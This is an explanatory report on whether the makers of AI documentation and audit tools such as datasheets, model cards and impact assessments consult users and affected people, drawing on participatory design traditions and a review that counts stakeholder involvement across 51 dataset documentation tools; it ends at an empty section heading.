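# Whether users are consulted when AI documentation and audit tools are designed

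## What AI documentation and audit tools are, and who their users are

AI documentation tools are templates, question lists, schemas and programs for recording facts about a dataset, a model or a whole AI system, such as where the data came from, what the model is for, how often it errs and for whom. Audit tools are software, procedures and other resources that help someone examine an AI system and hold its maker to account. The best-known documentation templates all date from 2018, when a company could buy or download a face-analysis model with almost no information about how well it worked on different people. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) describes how Joy Buolamwini, a graduate student at the MIT Media Lab, found that commercial systems already on the market failed to detect her face. She and other researchers later showed that such systems made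 disproportionate errors on darker-skinned women. The 2018 templates were an attempt to reveal such faults earlier, when someone is choosing a dataset or a model.

The researchers, companies and public bodies that design these tools (the tool makers) decide which questions go on the form. Other people have to answer the questions, and a third group has to work with whatever answers they give.

### The main kinds of tool

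A datasheet is a set of written answers about a dataset. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018) proposed the format in *Datasheets for Datasets*, with some fifty questions grouped by stage of the dataset's life, from motivation and composition through collection to distribution and maintenance. Typical questions are "For what purpose was the dataset created?" and "Are there tasks for which the dataset should not be used?" Gebru and colleagues recommend that dataset builders read all the questions before collecting data, then answer each group at the matching stage. They worded the questions to discourage a bare yes or no, and they advise against automating the answers because they want builders to reflect on their choices while there is still time to change them. Many later tools automate at least part of the documentation. Reynolds-Cuéllar, Wong-Villacres and colleagues (2026), in *From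 Reflection to Repair*, reviewed 51 tools for documenting datasets and found that 25 depend on manual writing, 17 mix human text with software and 9 run almost wholly on machine-readable information.

A model card does the same job for a trained model, in one or two pages. Its sections cover intended use, training and evaluation data, performance and ethical considerations, and the prompts include "What risks may be present in model usage?" and "Were there any relevant groups that were not represented in the evaluation dataset?" The core of the card is a breakdown of errors by group and by combinations of groups. Mitchell and colleagues filled in an example card for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups. An overall accuracy figure would have hidden this, and a developer who reads the card can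 decide not to use the model where such errors matter. Datasheets and model cards remain the usual points of reference. *From Machine Learning Documentation to Requirements* (2025) counts more than 2,000 citations for each and notes that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing open models, has adopted model cards.

*FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018) moved documentation from the dataset or model to the finished AI service, a function that customers call over the cloud, such as turning speech into text. One service may combine many models, and it can be unsafe even if each part is safe. A FactSheet covers purpose, performance, safety, security and lineage (the history of the data and model versions), with questions such as "What is the intended use of the service output?" The IBM group doubted that a single list of questions would suit every industry. After making FactSheets for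 nearly two dozen models, Richards, Piorkowski and colleagues (2020) concluded in *A Methodology for Creating AI FactSheets* that model validators, business owners and regulators may each need a different one.

Impact assessment forms deal with how a system affects people more than with how it is built. Canada's federal government requires one for automated decision systems, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. This online questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The risk score is reduced by 15 percent if the department earns at least 80 percent of the mitigation points, and the final score places the system on one of four levels. Higher levels bring stricter requirements, for example for peer review and human involvement. A department completes the form at the start of design and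 again before the system goes into production, and must publish the final result. Microsoft has its own template, in which a team lists the stakeholders for each intended use and the possible benefits and harms to each stakeholder.

Audit tools are more varied. Ojewale, Steed and colleagues (2024), in *Towards AI Accountability Infrastructure*, gathered 390 of them and sorted them by the stage of an audit they serve: discovering harms, setting standards, gaining access to a company's data, collecting data independently, analysing performance, communicating results, and advocacy. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm, is a tool for discovering harms. Fairlearn and IBM's AI Fairness 360, software toolkits that measure whether a model treats groups differently, are tools for analysing performance. Nearly half of the 390 help with setting standards. These include checklists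 and model cards, so documentation tools and audit tools overlap. An auditor may use a model card as evidence even if an engineer originally wrote it for a colleague.

### Four groups of users

Authors in this field often write of "stakeholders", meaning anyone with an interest in a tool. The term covers at least four groups with different interests.

Producers, who fill in the documentation, are usually engineers or data scientists, though lawyers, product managers and compliance staff may contribute. Some readers work in the same organisation, such as the colleague who reuses a dataset, the validator who must approve a model or the executive who decides on a launch. Other readers are outsiders, such as buyers, regulators and researchers. Auditors can be either. Ojewale and colleagues distinguish internal auditors, who work for the company but apart from its product teams, from external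 auditors such as journalists, lawyers and civil society groups, who often struggle to get the data they need. The fourth group is the people affected by a system's outputs, whether or not they use the system or read anything about it.

Winecoff and Bogen (2024), in *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation*, use a simpler pair, producers and consumers of documentation, and acknowledge that one person can be both. For example, a compliance team reads what the engineers have written about a system, then writes its own document telling them what they may do with it. The pair is useful for studying work inside a company, but it leaves out people who neither write nor read the documentation. *Interpretable to Whom?* (2018), which sorts people by their role around a machine learning system, includes them in two groups that need not overlap: decision-subjects, about whom someone makes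 a decision with the system's help, and data-subjects, whose personal data was used to train it.

Tool makers have mostly written for technical readers. Gebru and colleagues name dataset creators and dataset consumers as the two key groups, and add that datasheets may also be valuable to policy makers, consumer advocates, affected communities and people who appear in the data. Mitchell and colleagues go further, with intended readers ranging from model developers to "impacted individuals", who might use a card to seek a remedy. But *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) repeats a concern that the cards suit practitioners and regulators better than the people whom a model's outputs affect. In *Documentation Practices of Artificial Intelligence*, Arnold, Yesilbas and colleagues (2024) reviewed 39 studies that propose documentation checklists and classified their audiences as 61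 percent developers, 16 percent decision makers, 13 percent compliance officers and 11 percent end users. None of these categories covers people who are subject to a system but don't operate it, so the review cannot show how many checklists are meant for them.

The word "consumer" adds confusion because it refers to different people in different papers. To Gebru and colleagues, a dataset consumer is someone who picks a dataset for a task, typically a researcher or an engineer, but the "consumer advocates" in the same article are advocates for the public. In the original FactSheets proposal, Arnold and colleagues at IBM write that the consumers of an AI service "tend to be developers". Richards and colleagues explain their method with an invented example in which a data scientist produces facts and the consumer of those facts is an employee who validates the data scientist's model. In *Human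 Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), a study of industry practice, "model consumers" are the intended end users of a model's information and decisions. *Evaluating a Methodology for Increasing AI Transparency* (2022) extends the term to review boards, regulators, sales staff and people affected by the product. A tool maker who reports having "consulted consumers" may have talked to a colleague or to members of the public, so "reader" is a safer word for the person who opens the document.

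### One hiring model and its paperwork

Suppose a software firm builds a model that scores recorded job interviews. A data engineer assembles recordings from past hiring rounds and writes the datasheet. She notes which age groups and accents are scarce in the data and whether the speakers agreed to this use of their voices. She already knows all of this, so the datasheet mostly benefits other people. A data scientist on her team reads it, trains the model and writes the model card, with separate error rates for men and women and for older and younger applicants, so he both reads and writes documentation. A validator in the firm's risk department reviews both documents before the release.

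After the model card is released, an employer's procurement officer compares it with a competitor's. *Responsible AI in Recruitment*, a guide from the British Department for Science, Innovation and Technology for organisations that buy such systems, includes model cards, impact assessments and bias audits among the checks they can use. If the employer is a Canadian federal department and the model will help decide whom it hires, the department's own staff must complete the impact assessment, which makes them producers of documentation as well as users. Later, a journalist collects applicants' results and runs them through a fairness toolkit.

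Nobody in this chain has written documentation for the applicant. She speaks into a microphone, the model gives her a middling score, and a recruiter invites someone else. The datasheet lists people like her as a subpopulation, the model card reports error rates for them, and in the impact assessment they are clients, with a departmental rating of the impact on their rights and economic interests. The model card template has a line for an address where anyone may send comments, but to use it she would need to know which model scored her, know that the model had a card, and understand a false negative rate.

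The Canadian example resembles a real case. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat bought a platform from the company Knockri to assess audio interviews in a pilot for administrative and executive posts, according to its *Privacy Impact Assessment Summary for Using Artificial Intelligence to Automate Candidate Evaluations*. The secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for the project list two of the buyer's employees as respondents, a strategic analyst and a director in the secretariat's human resources division.

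### Borrowed forms

The early templates were modelled on documents from other industries. Gebru and colleagues borrowed from electronics, where every component comes with a datasheet giving its operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Mitchell and colleagues modelled their out-of-scope uses section on warning labels for food and toys. FactSheets follow the supplier's declaration of conformity, a manufacturer's written assurance that a product meets a standard. Such declarations are often voluntary, and the supplier runs the tests itself, although US law requires an accepted outside laboratory for children's products. Impact assessments resemble the environmental impact statement, a public document that US law requires before large construction projects. Arnold and colleagues cite a proposal by the legal scholar Andrew Selbst to require similar statements for algorithms.

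*The Dataset Nutrition Label* (Holland, Hosny and colleagues, 2018) models its label for datasets on the food label and reviews evidence that the food label works. Congress made the food label compulsory in the United States in 1990. In one survey, more than 80 percent of shoppers reported looking at it when they chose food. In another, five years after the law, about a third had stopped buying something because of what they read on the label. Shoppers found the "Daily Value" percentages confusing, however. The dataset label has modules for information such as provenance, summary statistics and correlations, but only the basic metadata module is compulsory. Its primary audience is "data specialists".

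AI documentation tools copied the formats of food labels, electronics datasheets and declarations of conformity, but not the users and standards that made the originals useful. Shoppers can use food labels to compare rival products because the law requires those products to carry the same kind of label. A developer choosing between two datasets is in a somewhat similar position if both have labels, but a job applicant assessed by a model cannot pick a different one. Electronics datasheets rest on standards from bodies such as the International Electrotechnical Commission, which says it draws on close to 20,000 experts from industry, government and consumer groups. A declaration of conformity also needs a standard to conform to. Arnold and colleagues saw that AI services had none, and wrote that suppliers, consumers, standards bodies and civil society would all have to take part in reaching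 one. AI documentation needs its own equivalents of these users and standards committees, and one way to find them is to ask people what they need.

Judging whether tool makers consulted users requires knowing whom they asked, whether they asked before or after drafting the tool, and what changed as a result. Gebru and colleagues wrote the first datasheet questions from their own experience as researchers and tried them on two well-known datasets. They then took the draft to product teams at two large technology companies, to dozens of researchers, practitioners and civil servants, and to outside lawyers. Product teams tended to skip legal and ethical questions when these were grouped in one section, so Gebru and colleagues moved that material into the other sections. After the lawyers commented, they replaced questions that asked outright about compliance with regulations with factual ones.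 Both changes made the form easier for producers to answer, but regulators or people whose faces are in the data may not have wanted them. "Datasheets for Datasets" mentions consulting civil servants but not affected people, and it does not tie any particular change to a reader's request.

In the method proposed by Richards and colleagues, the team interviews future readers, then producers, and only afterwards drafts a template. They suggest starting with a half-hour conversation with one person in each role. For the Canadian form, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reports consulting public institutions, academia and civil society, but doesn't say which questions resulted. The form also has four questions about whom a department consulted on its own system, which is different from consultation on the form itself. A department can consult widely about a hiring model using a form on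 which no job applicant was ever consulted. The effects of consultation are the hardest part to document. Among the 51 dataset tools that Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues examined, only two came with a report that stakeholders' views were both sought and built into the design.

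## What participatory design asks for, and how degrees of participation are told apart

Participatory design is a tradition in which the people who will use a system, or live with its effects, share in decisions about its design. It began in Scandinavia in the 1970s, when trade unions wanted a say over the computers that employers were bringing into factories and offices. Researchers have since devised scales of how much say people get, which distinguish a tool maker who sent out a survey from one who gave future readers a veto.

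### From the repair shop to the newspaper

The Norwegian Iron and Metal Workers' Union started the first of these projects in 1971. In *Scandinavian Design*, Pelle Ehn, who worked on two of its successors, writes that researchers and union officials first planned a conventional study of planning systems, with local unions as reference groups. The union found that it could not use the findings in its daily work, so local unions began choosing the problems, and the researchers helped them. In 1975 a national agreement required Norwegian employers to tell shop stewards about new computer systems before decisions took effect, in language that non-specialists could follow.

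The Swedish project DEMOS showed that workers can be represented on a committee and still have little influence. At a railway repair shop in Örebro, management was developing a program that would dictate each step of a job, down to crawling into position and removing a cotter pin. Union representatives sat in management's project groups, but Ehn judges their influence there "more or less illusory", because the discussions stayed technical and never addressed how the shop should plan its work. The union set up its own 14-member investigation with the researchers' help and demanded a halt until the two sides had an agreement. Repair workers then drew up a plan for running the shop without the program.

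UTOPIA, which began in 1981, went further: the Nordic Graphic Workers' Union and researchers in Sweden and Denmark set out to design an alternative to the products on the market for newspaper page make-up and image processing. In *Designing Democracy*, Lundin (2005) traces the project's premise to a 1980 research programme. Unions could bargain over how an employer introduced a technology, but the available products already ruled out much of what they wanted. Bødker, Ehn and colleagues recall in *Co-operative Design* that five union members worked alongside the researchers.

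The researchers first tried interviews and written system descriptions, which the graphic workers found too abstract. The team made progress when it built mock-ups: a wooden mouse, a cardboard laser printer, paper menus, and slides of possible screens. The workers assembled pages with these props, showing skills they had trouble putting into words.

The project published its requirements in 1983, and unions used them in bargaining. A Swedish supplier built a pilot system and newspapers tested it, but the supplier ran short of capital and sold the rights before it had a finished product. UTOPIA also gave only some of the affected workers a say. Bjerknes and Bratteteig (1995), in *User Participation and Democracy*, argue that it supported the graphic workers at the expense of the women who typed in the journalists' copy, whose jobs the new technology also threatened.

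### Two arguments for participation

Ehn separates a political argument for participation from a technical one. The political argument is that people have a right to take part in decisions that govern their work, whether or not their participation produces a better system. Swedish law partly recognized this right in 1977. Employers had to negotiate with the union before making major changes in production, but if the talks failed, the employer decided.

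The technical argument is that graphic workers know how to make up a page and designers know what a computer can do, so neither can design a good page make-up system alone. This is a claim about results, so evidence can count against it. It also justifies less participation, because once the designers have learned what the workers know, it gives no reason to let the workers decide anything.

Bjerknes and Bratteteig list another reason often given alongside these, that participation gives people realistic expectations and reduces resistance to change. This mostly helps whoever is introducing the system. They also distinguish participation, meaning involvement in design work, from influence, meaning power over design decisions. The union representatives in Örebro participated but had little influence.

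For AI documentation, the argument from knowledge favours the data engineer who fills in a datasheet, since she can tell the tool maker which questions she has no means of answering, while the argument from right favours the job applicant whose prospects the model affects. The applicant also has useful knowledge, such as what she would need in order to challenge a score, but a tool maker who accepts only the argument from knowledge will probably start with the engineer and may never consult the applicant.

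### Arnstein's ladder

The best-known scale of participation comes from American city planning. Sherry Arnstein had been chief adviser on citizen participation to Model Cities, a federal programme for poor urban neighbourhoods. *A Ladder of Citizen Participation* (Arnstein, 1969) ranks eight kinds of involvement by how much power residents have over the outcome.

| Rung | What happens | An example from Arnstein |
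|---|---|---|
| 1. Manipulation | Officials put residents on committees to win their support | Residents endorse a new service centre without learning that it will only refer them to the same old agencies |
| 2. Therapy | Officials treat residents as the problem to be cured | A father complains about a hospital after his baby dies, and a local board invites him to child-care classes |
| 3. Informing | Information flows one way, often late | Providence plans four playgrounds for a white district and two for a black one, and an official meets objections with jargon |
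| 4. Consultation | Officials collect opinions and promise nothing | New Haven officials ask a meeting for a show of hands on a proposal that residents had no part in writing |
| 5. Placation | Residents advise, and officials judge the advice | A few hand-picked poor people sit on a board where others hold the majority |
| 6. Partnership | Both sides negotiate, and neither can change the rules alone | Philadelphia residents win five of eleven seats and can hold up plans on their way to the city council |
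| 7. Delegated power | Residents have the dominant say over a programme | A New Haven neighbourhood corporation receives $110,000 of a $117,000 planning grant and 11 of 21 board seats |
| 8. Citizen control | Residents run a programme or institution | A Harlem council manages its own metal foundry |

On Arnstein's ladder of participation, the bottom two rungs are non-participation, the next three are tokenism and the top three are citizen power. Only about fifteen of the first seventy-five Model Cities had shared power with residents to any significant degree, and in all but one of those, angry residents had forced the negotiation.

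Arnstein's treatment of consultation matters most here because tool makers usually report surveys and meetings. Repeated surveys found that poor mothers wanted playgrounds above all, but Arnstein points out that most of them answered without knowing the other options. They might have ranked playgrounds lower had they known that free health insurance was possible. Consultation does sometimes change a plan, as it did in Denver, where planners assumed that residents who paid high prices at local shops needed consumer education. The residents explained that those shopkeepers also gave credit and cashed welfare cheques, and the two sides agreed to set up credit institutions instead. So a low rung can still lead to integration of input, a traceable change that follows from what people said, although the residents had no assurance that it would.

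On this ladder, publishing a document about a system is a modest form of participation. *The urban right to AI* (2026) classes transparency reports, user surveys and one-off consultations as tokenistic practices in AI governance when they come without an enforceable right of influence. A model card that an applicant can read but not respond to belongs on the third rung, regardless of who designed the template.

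Arnstein admitted that the ladder was crude, since real programmes might need 150 rungs and neither residents nor officials form a single bloc. *Gradual Voluntary Participation* (2026), a framework for AI in newsrooms, replaces the ladder with a matrix of depth and scope, because a journalist may be deeply involved in the technical work and hardly at all in policy.

### A scale made for AI

In *The Participatory Turn in AI Design*, Delgado, Madaio and colleagues (2023) drew on nine traditions of participation to build a scale with four modes for AI projects. A project consults people when it asks for their preferences, for example by having them rank policies. It includes them when they deliberate about options someone else has defined, and collaborates with them when they help create the options. People own a project when they shape both its outcome and the procedure for reaching it. Each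 mode can apply to four dimensions: why the project wants participation, what is open to discussion, who takes part, and what form the participation takes. Delgado and colleagues do not hold that every project should aim for ownership.

They then coded 80 research papers that reported participatory methods in AI design. All 80 projects let people shape the user interface. Only 8 took input on the model, such as its features or decision thresholds, and only 8 involved people in setting the system's scope and purpose. Project leaders chose the participants in 74 of the projects. Of the 68 projects that used methods such as surveys, interviews and role-play to draw out preferences or values, 57 involved their participants only once. One of the twelve researchers and practitioners they interviewed said, "when I say participatory, I mean two hours".

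These papers' authors described their own work as participatory, so AI development in general probably involves people less. No project allowed participants to reject AI as the solution, but this is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search covered only AI projects and would probably have missed any that dropped AI.

Researchers who use the scale may define its modes differently, so a count of consultative projects depends on the definitions used. *Scenarios in Computing Research* (2025) applied the four modes to 59 works that use imagined futures, and classified 21 as "consult" and 17 as "collaborate". Its definition of "consult" covers people deliberating about predefined policy options, which Delgado and colleagues give as an example of "include".

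### Three neighbours of participatory design

Several other design traditions involve users, and papers often conflate them. User-centred design brings in end users when designers are finding out what people need and again when they are evaluating a design, but the designers do the work in between. For a model card, designers would interview validators, draft the card themselves and then watch validators try it.

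Value-sensitive design considers both users and indirect stakeholders, who are affected by a system but never operate it. It aims to identify their values and build them into the design. A designer might conclude that job applicants care about dignity and a fair hearing, and add questions about both to a documentation form without any applicant editing it.

In co-design, future users and designers create a product together throughout the whole process. Delgado and colleagues place it close to participatory design, but without the explicit politics. Co-design tends to concentrate on a particular product, while participatory design also questions the arrangements around it. For example, a co-design group would write a better model card for a hiring model, while the Örebro repair workers would have asked whether a model should score interviews at all.

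### How the usual methods work

*Participatory AI* (2025) argues for the Scandinavian approach and criticizes Delgado and colleagues' framework for lacking concrete methods for involving people directly. Five methods come up repeatedly in the design of forms and standards, and they differ in who makes the final choice.

Needs interviews take place before there is anything to show users. The tool maker picks people from each group of future users and asks about their present work, for instance by having a validator talk through the last model she refused to approve. A researcher sorts the answers into themes and rewrites these as requirements, and the tool maker decides which ones the form will meet. The main weakness, which the UTOPIA project encountered, is that people cannot easily describe skills they use without thinking.

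In a co-design workshop, participants first learn about each other's jobs, then sketch or rearrange parts of the tool in small groups, often with role-play or paper prototypes, and compare the results. The organisers write a draft and bring it back to the next session. The participants decide what the draft contains, but the tool maker decides what stays in the published version unless the ground rules provide otherwise.

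In a prototype critique, the tool maker gives a user an existing draft and a realistic task, such as filling in a card for a model she built last month, then watches where she hesitates and asks why. The session produces a list of faults, and the tool maker chooses which to fix. This is a good way to find questions that nobody can answer, but a poor way to find out that people needed a different document. Delgado and colleagues note that critics call it "pseudo-participation" when people only select or evaluate choices that designers have already made.

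The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s, seeks agreement among experts who never meet. Organisers send a panel a list of candidate items, such as fields for a reporting form, and each member rates them anonymously. Members then see a summary of the ratings and comments and rate the items again, usually for two or three rounds. The organisers keep the items that pass a threshold, often 70 or 80 percent agreement, and list them with their levels of agreement. The panel's votes decide each item, but the organisers choose the panel, the threshold and usually the first list. Anonymity stops a senior member from swaying the rest. However, the threshold works against minorities. On a panel of nineteen clinicians and one patient, an item that matters only to the patient will fail.

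Public comment is the most open of the five. A public body publishes a full draft, anyone may comment by a deadline, and officials read the comments and issue a final text. The body keeps the decision, so this is consultation in Arnstein's sense. But US federal agencies must respond to significant comments in rulemaking, and a court can set aside a rule if they don't. Readers can therefore often trace a change to a comment, which is seldom possible with interviews. In practice, commenting suits organisations with staff to read long drafts.

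In most of these methods, someone has to turn what people said into something a designer can use. For *From Fitting Participation to Forging Relationships*, Cooper and Zafiroglu (2024) interviewed 18 people who do this for machine learning projects. The interviewees struggled to fit messy accounts of people's lives into the structured data that the engineers' workflow required, and often found that people affected by a system were harder to involve than its end users. Cooper and Zafiroglu looked for projects with a reputation for collaboration, so careless work is unlikely to explain these difficulties.

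### One template made in four ways

Suppose a research group writes a model card template for hiring models, and a job applicant wants it to explain how to challenge a score.

The researchers might contact nobody. They read earlier templates, write their questions, fill in a card for a public model and publish. Filling in the card is a feasibility test, which shows that the form works for the people who wrote it. The template falls below the lowest level of Delgado and colleagues' scale, and the applicant's request never comes up.

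The group might instead "consult" people by sending engineers, validators, procurement officers and recent applicants a survey that asks them to rank ten proposed fields. None of the fields covers how to challenge a score, so one applicant suggests this in the comment box. The researchers think the suggestion is fair but leave it out, because they see a card as a description of the model and appeals as the employer's responsibility. If they had brought everyone together to debate the ten fields, that would have counted as "include", a higher degree of participation, although the researchers would still have chosen the fields.

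If the group collaborates, it holds three workshops. Applicants and procurement officers draft a section on challenges. An engineer objects that she cannot know every employer's procedure, so they agree on a field for the employer to fill in. But the researchers control the final edit, and they cut the section down to a contact address.

With shared control, a joint board publishes the template. Jobseekers' organisations hold half the seats and have money for their own technical adviser. No version goes out unless both halves agree, so the researchers have to bargain. They might accept the section in return for dropping two others, or the board might decide that applicants need a letter from the employer more than they need a card. This is partnership on Arnstein's ladder, and it lies between collaboration and ownership on Delgado and colleagues' scale.

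The same template can score differently for different groups of users. If only engineers had come to the three workshops, the template's designers would have collaborated with producers and not involved applicants at all, yet they could still have truthfully called the template "co-designed with users". A high score also doesn't make a form good, since a joint board could agree on a forty-page form that no employer reads.

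### How loosely people use the word

Fassbender, Kuehnlein and Henderson (2025), in *Facing the ambiguities of participation in data-driven projects*, screened 1,642 items from a search of the literature of 2012 to 2022 and found 27 projects to analyse. They counted a project as participatory if outsiders either handled data for it or helped govern it, and did not mean this as a standard of quality. The projects vary widely. In the Great Backyard Bird Count, volunteers report birds. A record of killings by American police takes data from the public but is run by one journalist. In MIDATA, a health data cooperative, participants decide on requests for access.

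People outside the organisation helped to acquire data in 21 of the 27 projects. Only five explicitly involved them in planning, and the extent of their involvement varied widely. For one biobank, the organisers interviewed 52 scientists and patients about data sharing and then drafted the policy themselves. For a British acute care database, patients joined a workshop and helped to write the procedure for data requests. Fassbender and colleagues worked from published descriptions, so some projects may have shared more power than those descriptions show.

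They also give a reason to stop short of full control in some cases. Outsiders had a limited role in governing a shared database on chemical hazards in building materials, to keep lobbyists from steering it. Field Reid and Modhvadia (2024), in *Participatory and inclusive data stewardship*, likewise find that more participation does not always bring more power, since some organisations depend on donated data but give the donors little control over its use.

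Newer definitions try to narrow the term "participation" by considering the effect of people's input. *Traceable, Enforceable, and Compensable Participation* (2026) requires a record of people's influence, linked to a change in the AI system or the rules around it, but accepts data labelling as a form of participation. *Voices in the Loop* (2026), a map of participatory AI projects, excludes user testing that had no influence on decisions and looks for points where people's input could change the outcome. By that rule, the members of the health cooperative would count as participants, but the birdwatchers would not.

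## How often makers of dataset documentation tools involve stakeholders

The most direct count so far comes from the February 2026 review by Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues. They found that the makers of 10 out of 51 dataset documentation tools had involved stakeholders at some stage, and that only two had built the stakeholders' input into the tool. They use the count as part of their case that researchers should pause building new documentation tools. The figure of 10 is a reasonable guide to what tool makers publish about their own methods. The figure of two looks too low, judging by several of the 51 tools. Neither figure shows how often tool makers consult regulators.

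### From 1,582 search results to 51 tools

In February 2025 the reviewers searched Google, Google Scholar and seven research libraries and archives for phrases that pair "dataset" with words such as "documentation", "provenance" and "datasheet". They also followed up references. After removing duplicates they had 1,582 items. They discarded 1,408 based on the title and abstract, read the other 174 in full and kept 59.

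Keyword searching worked poorly for this subject. A search of the digital library of the IEEE, an engineers' association, returned 891 items, and the reviewers kept three of them in their final set of 59. They found another 32 items by following references and kept 15. Tool makers evidently describe their work in many ways, so the search probably missed some tools. It is hard to guess whether the makers of those tools consulted stakeholders more or less.

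Of the 59 publications Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues reviewed, 51 present a tool and eight are studies of documentation in practice. They coded the publications using ten questions, one of which concerns integration with wider ecosystems, other tools or regulation. None of the questions covers whether stakeholders' input changed the tool, although the review reports a number for this.

The 51 tools also vary widely in kind. Alongside question lists such as datasheets, they include Goods, a system that organises Google's internal datasets in the background, and a paper on dataset watermarking, which hides a mark in data so that the owner can recognise it later. Few people would expect stakeholder interviews in the design of a watermark. Some tools appear more than once. Data statements, a format for describing language datasets, have three entries, from 2018, 2023 and 2024, and the Dataset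 Nutrition Label has two. The reviewers therefore counted publications that present a tool, and successive versions of the same tool can fall into different categories.

### The count, stage by stage

The reviewers sorted the 51 tools by how far stakeholders got.

| What the publication reports | Tools | Share of 51 |
|---|---|---|
| No mention of stakeholders | 30 | 58.8% |
| Stakeholders mentioned but not involved | 11 | 21.6% |
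| Stakeholders involved, input not integrated | 8 | 15.7% |
| Stakeholders involved, input integrated | 2 | 3.9% |

If the maker of a new datasheet for recordings of job interviews writes that recruiters need clear documentation, the tool belongs with the 21 whose makers mentioned stakeholders. If the maker talks to some recruiters, it joins the ten. It should join the last two only if those conversations change the form, for example by adding a question about accents.

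The first two rows add up to 41 of the 51 tools (80 percent) with no reported stakeholder involvement. Of the ten tools whose makers did involve people, eight (80 percent) show no integration of the input.

The diagram in Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues' paper shows 41 tools designed without users or stakeholders, including 30 whose makers never mentioned the subject. In the text, the researchers sometimes give only the 30 when they write that makers designed most tools "without including users and stakeholders." The figure of 59 percent therefore understates the share of tools designed without stakeholders.

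The reviewers also found that only 12 of the 51 tools had been evaluated in any way. Since ten tools involved stakeholders, at least two of those evaluations must have been done without them. These were presumably feasibility tests.

### Two meanings of "integrated"

The last row of the table is the least reliable, because the review describes it in two ways. In the text, the makers of two tools "described eliciting and integrating stakeholder input", but the diagram's caption refers to tools with "concrete features or guidance towards integration". The caption's wording sounds like help fitting the tool into an organisation's routine, such as a plug-in for software that engineers already use. A maker could supply a plug-in without changing the tool's questions in response to stakeholders, or the reverse.

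The reviewers repeat the caption's wording under a graph of how many tools come with features for integration; 13 of the 51 tools do. The "two" may therefore be just the overlap between those 13 tools and the ten that involved stakeholders. The text doesn't make clear whether this is so, and it conflicts with the diagram. According to the text, the makers of most of the remaining 21 tools described eliciting views without integrating them, but the diagram shows only eight such tools and 11 with no stakeholder involvement.

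The meaning of "mentioned" also varies. One passage uses it for engaging stakeholders during design, the caption for stakeholders at the design or use stage, and a later passage for discussing the importance of considering them at some point. A tool might count if its makers wrote only a sentence about why users matter, so the 21 are best read as tools whose makers discussed stakeholders, whether or not they involved any.

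### Checking the two against the tools

Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues do not list the ten tools that involved stakeholders or the two that integrated their input. However, at least five of the 51 publications themselves report that input changed the tool.

The 2024 revision of data statements involved practitioners. A data statement records facts about a language dataset, such as which language varieties it contains and who the speakers and annotators were. Bender and Friedman published the first version in 2018 after trying it on two datasets themselves. They warned that the format might exclude some researchers if the field standardised it too quickly, and called for studies with a wider range of people. In *Data Statements*, McMillan-Major, Bender and Friedman (2024) describe an online workshop they held in May 2020 for 38 practitioners from 16 countries, who brought 29 datasets to document.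 For two hours a day over three days, participants took turns as author and interviewer, with the interviewer questioning the author about the dataset. They reviewed one another's drafts and then discussed what was wrong with the format.

The workshop led to seven new sections in the format. Participants proposed five of them, including sections on limitations and on ethical review, and the other two arose from problems in the participants' drafts. Participants had put too much background information into the section on why the creators chose the data, because it came first, so the team added a header and a summary before it. They had also used a section meant for the quality of audio and video equipment to record scanning errors, unreliable data feeds and dead links, so the team broadened it to cover them. A table in the article attributes each revision to the workshop or to a later comparison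 with datasheets.

McMillan-Major and colleagues still made the final decisions. Some participants wanted software to generate parts of the statements, but the team declined, arguing that automation would distance authors from their data. Apart from one participant from legal scholarship, the workshop included only one group of stakeholders, people who create language datasets, and no one attended as a speaker whose words were in a dataset.

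Another of the 51 is STANDING Together, a set of recommendations for health datasets. Alderman, Palmer and colleagues (2024) developed it through a Delphi study, described in *Tackling algorithmic bias and promoting transparency in health datasets*. The first round of voting had 194 participants. At the final meeting, 26 people discussed every item, removed three and added one. The team published a record of what happened to each item and how its wording changed, which makes the participants' input easy to trace.

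Pushkarna, Zaldivar and Kjartansson (2022) say they refined *Data Cards*, Google's summary format for datasets, through work with 12 teams, a survey with 191 responses and a study with 30 internal experts. For *Healthsheet*, Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues (2022) adapted datasheets to health data and showed a draft to 21 experts who create or use such data. The interviewees worried most about unclear metadata, subjective labels and the criteria for including patients. One asked whether "sex" in a dataset meant sex at birth or gender. The researchers say the interviews improved the questionnaire, but they had decided what transparency should mean, and therefore what the questionnaire was for, before they spoke to any participant.

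### How *Datasheets for Datasets* gathered feedback

The fifth case is the best-known tool, and a reviewer could easily miss the consultation behind it. Gebru and colleagues first tried their questions on a dataset of faces and one of film reviews, chosen largely because their creators had documented them unusually well. The trial was easy, since most producers have far worse records to work from, but it still revealed gaps and redundant questions.

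When the datasheet team gave its questions to product teams, it worked with some of them to create datasheets for their own datasets and noted which questions failed to get the intended kind of answer. This resembles a prototype critique and was probably the most informative part of the process. Researchers, practitioners and civil servants commented more informally, after the datasheet team posted a draft of the article online in March 2018 and shared it directly and on social media.

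Besides the changes to the legal and ethical questions, the work with product teams led Gebru and colleagues to reword questions that invited a simple yes or no and to add a section on the uses of a dataset. These changes can be traced to input from producers and lawyers, so the tool meets the definition of integrated input for at least those two groups.

Gebru and colleagues do not explain where other changes came from. A January 2020 draft included a question about the resources consumed in collecting the data, including an estimate of the carbon footprint. The final version omits this question, and they do not say whether someone objected to it, found it impossible to answer or thought the form was too long. They also do not give the number of product teams, list the comments they rejected or describe how they weighed one person's request against another's.

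All of this takes up less than a page near the end of the 2020 draft, which has no sample, interview guide or results section. Much of the evidence that people outside the team took part is in the acknowledgements, which thank 57 people by name, along with everyone at a 2019 workshop of the Partnership on AI, a group of companies and civil society organisations. Three of the 57, Erik Learned-Miller, Bo Pang and Lillian Lee, had helped to create the two trial datasets. Reynolds-Cuéllar and colleagues cite the datasheets work as an example of makers who sought practitioners' views online, but they don't say which row of the table it went into.

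Counting these five tools raises the share that integrated input from 4 percent to about 10 percent. If the makers of all ten tools in the "involved" group had used the input they received, the figure would be 20 percent. Either way, most publications about dataset documentation tools do not report that anyone outside the team shaped the result.

### Why silence is weak evidence

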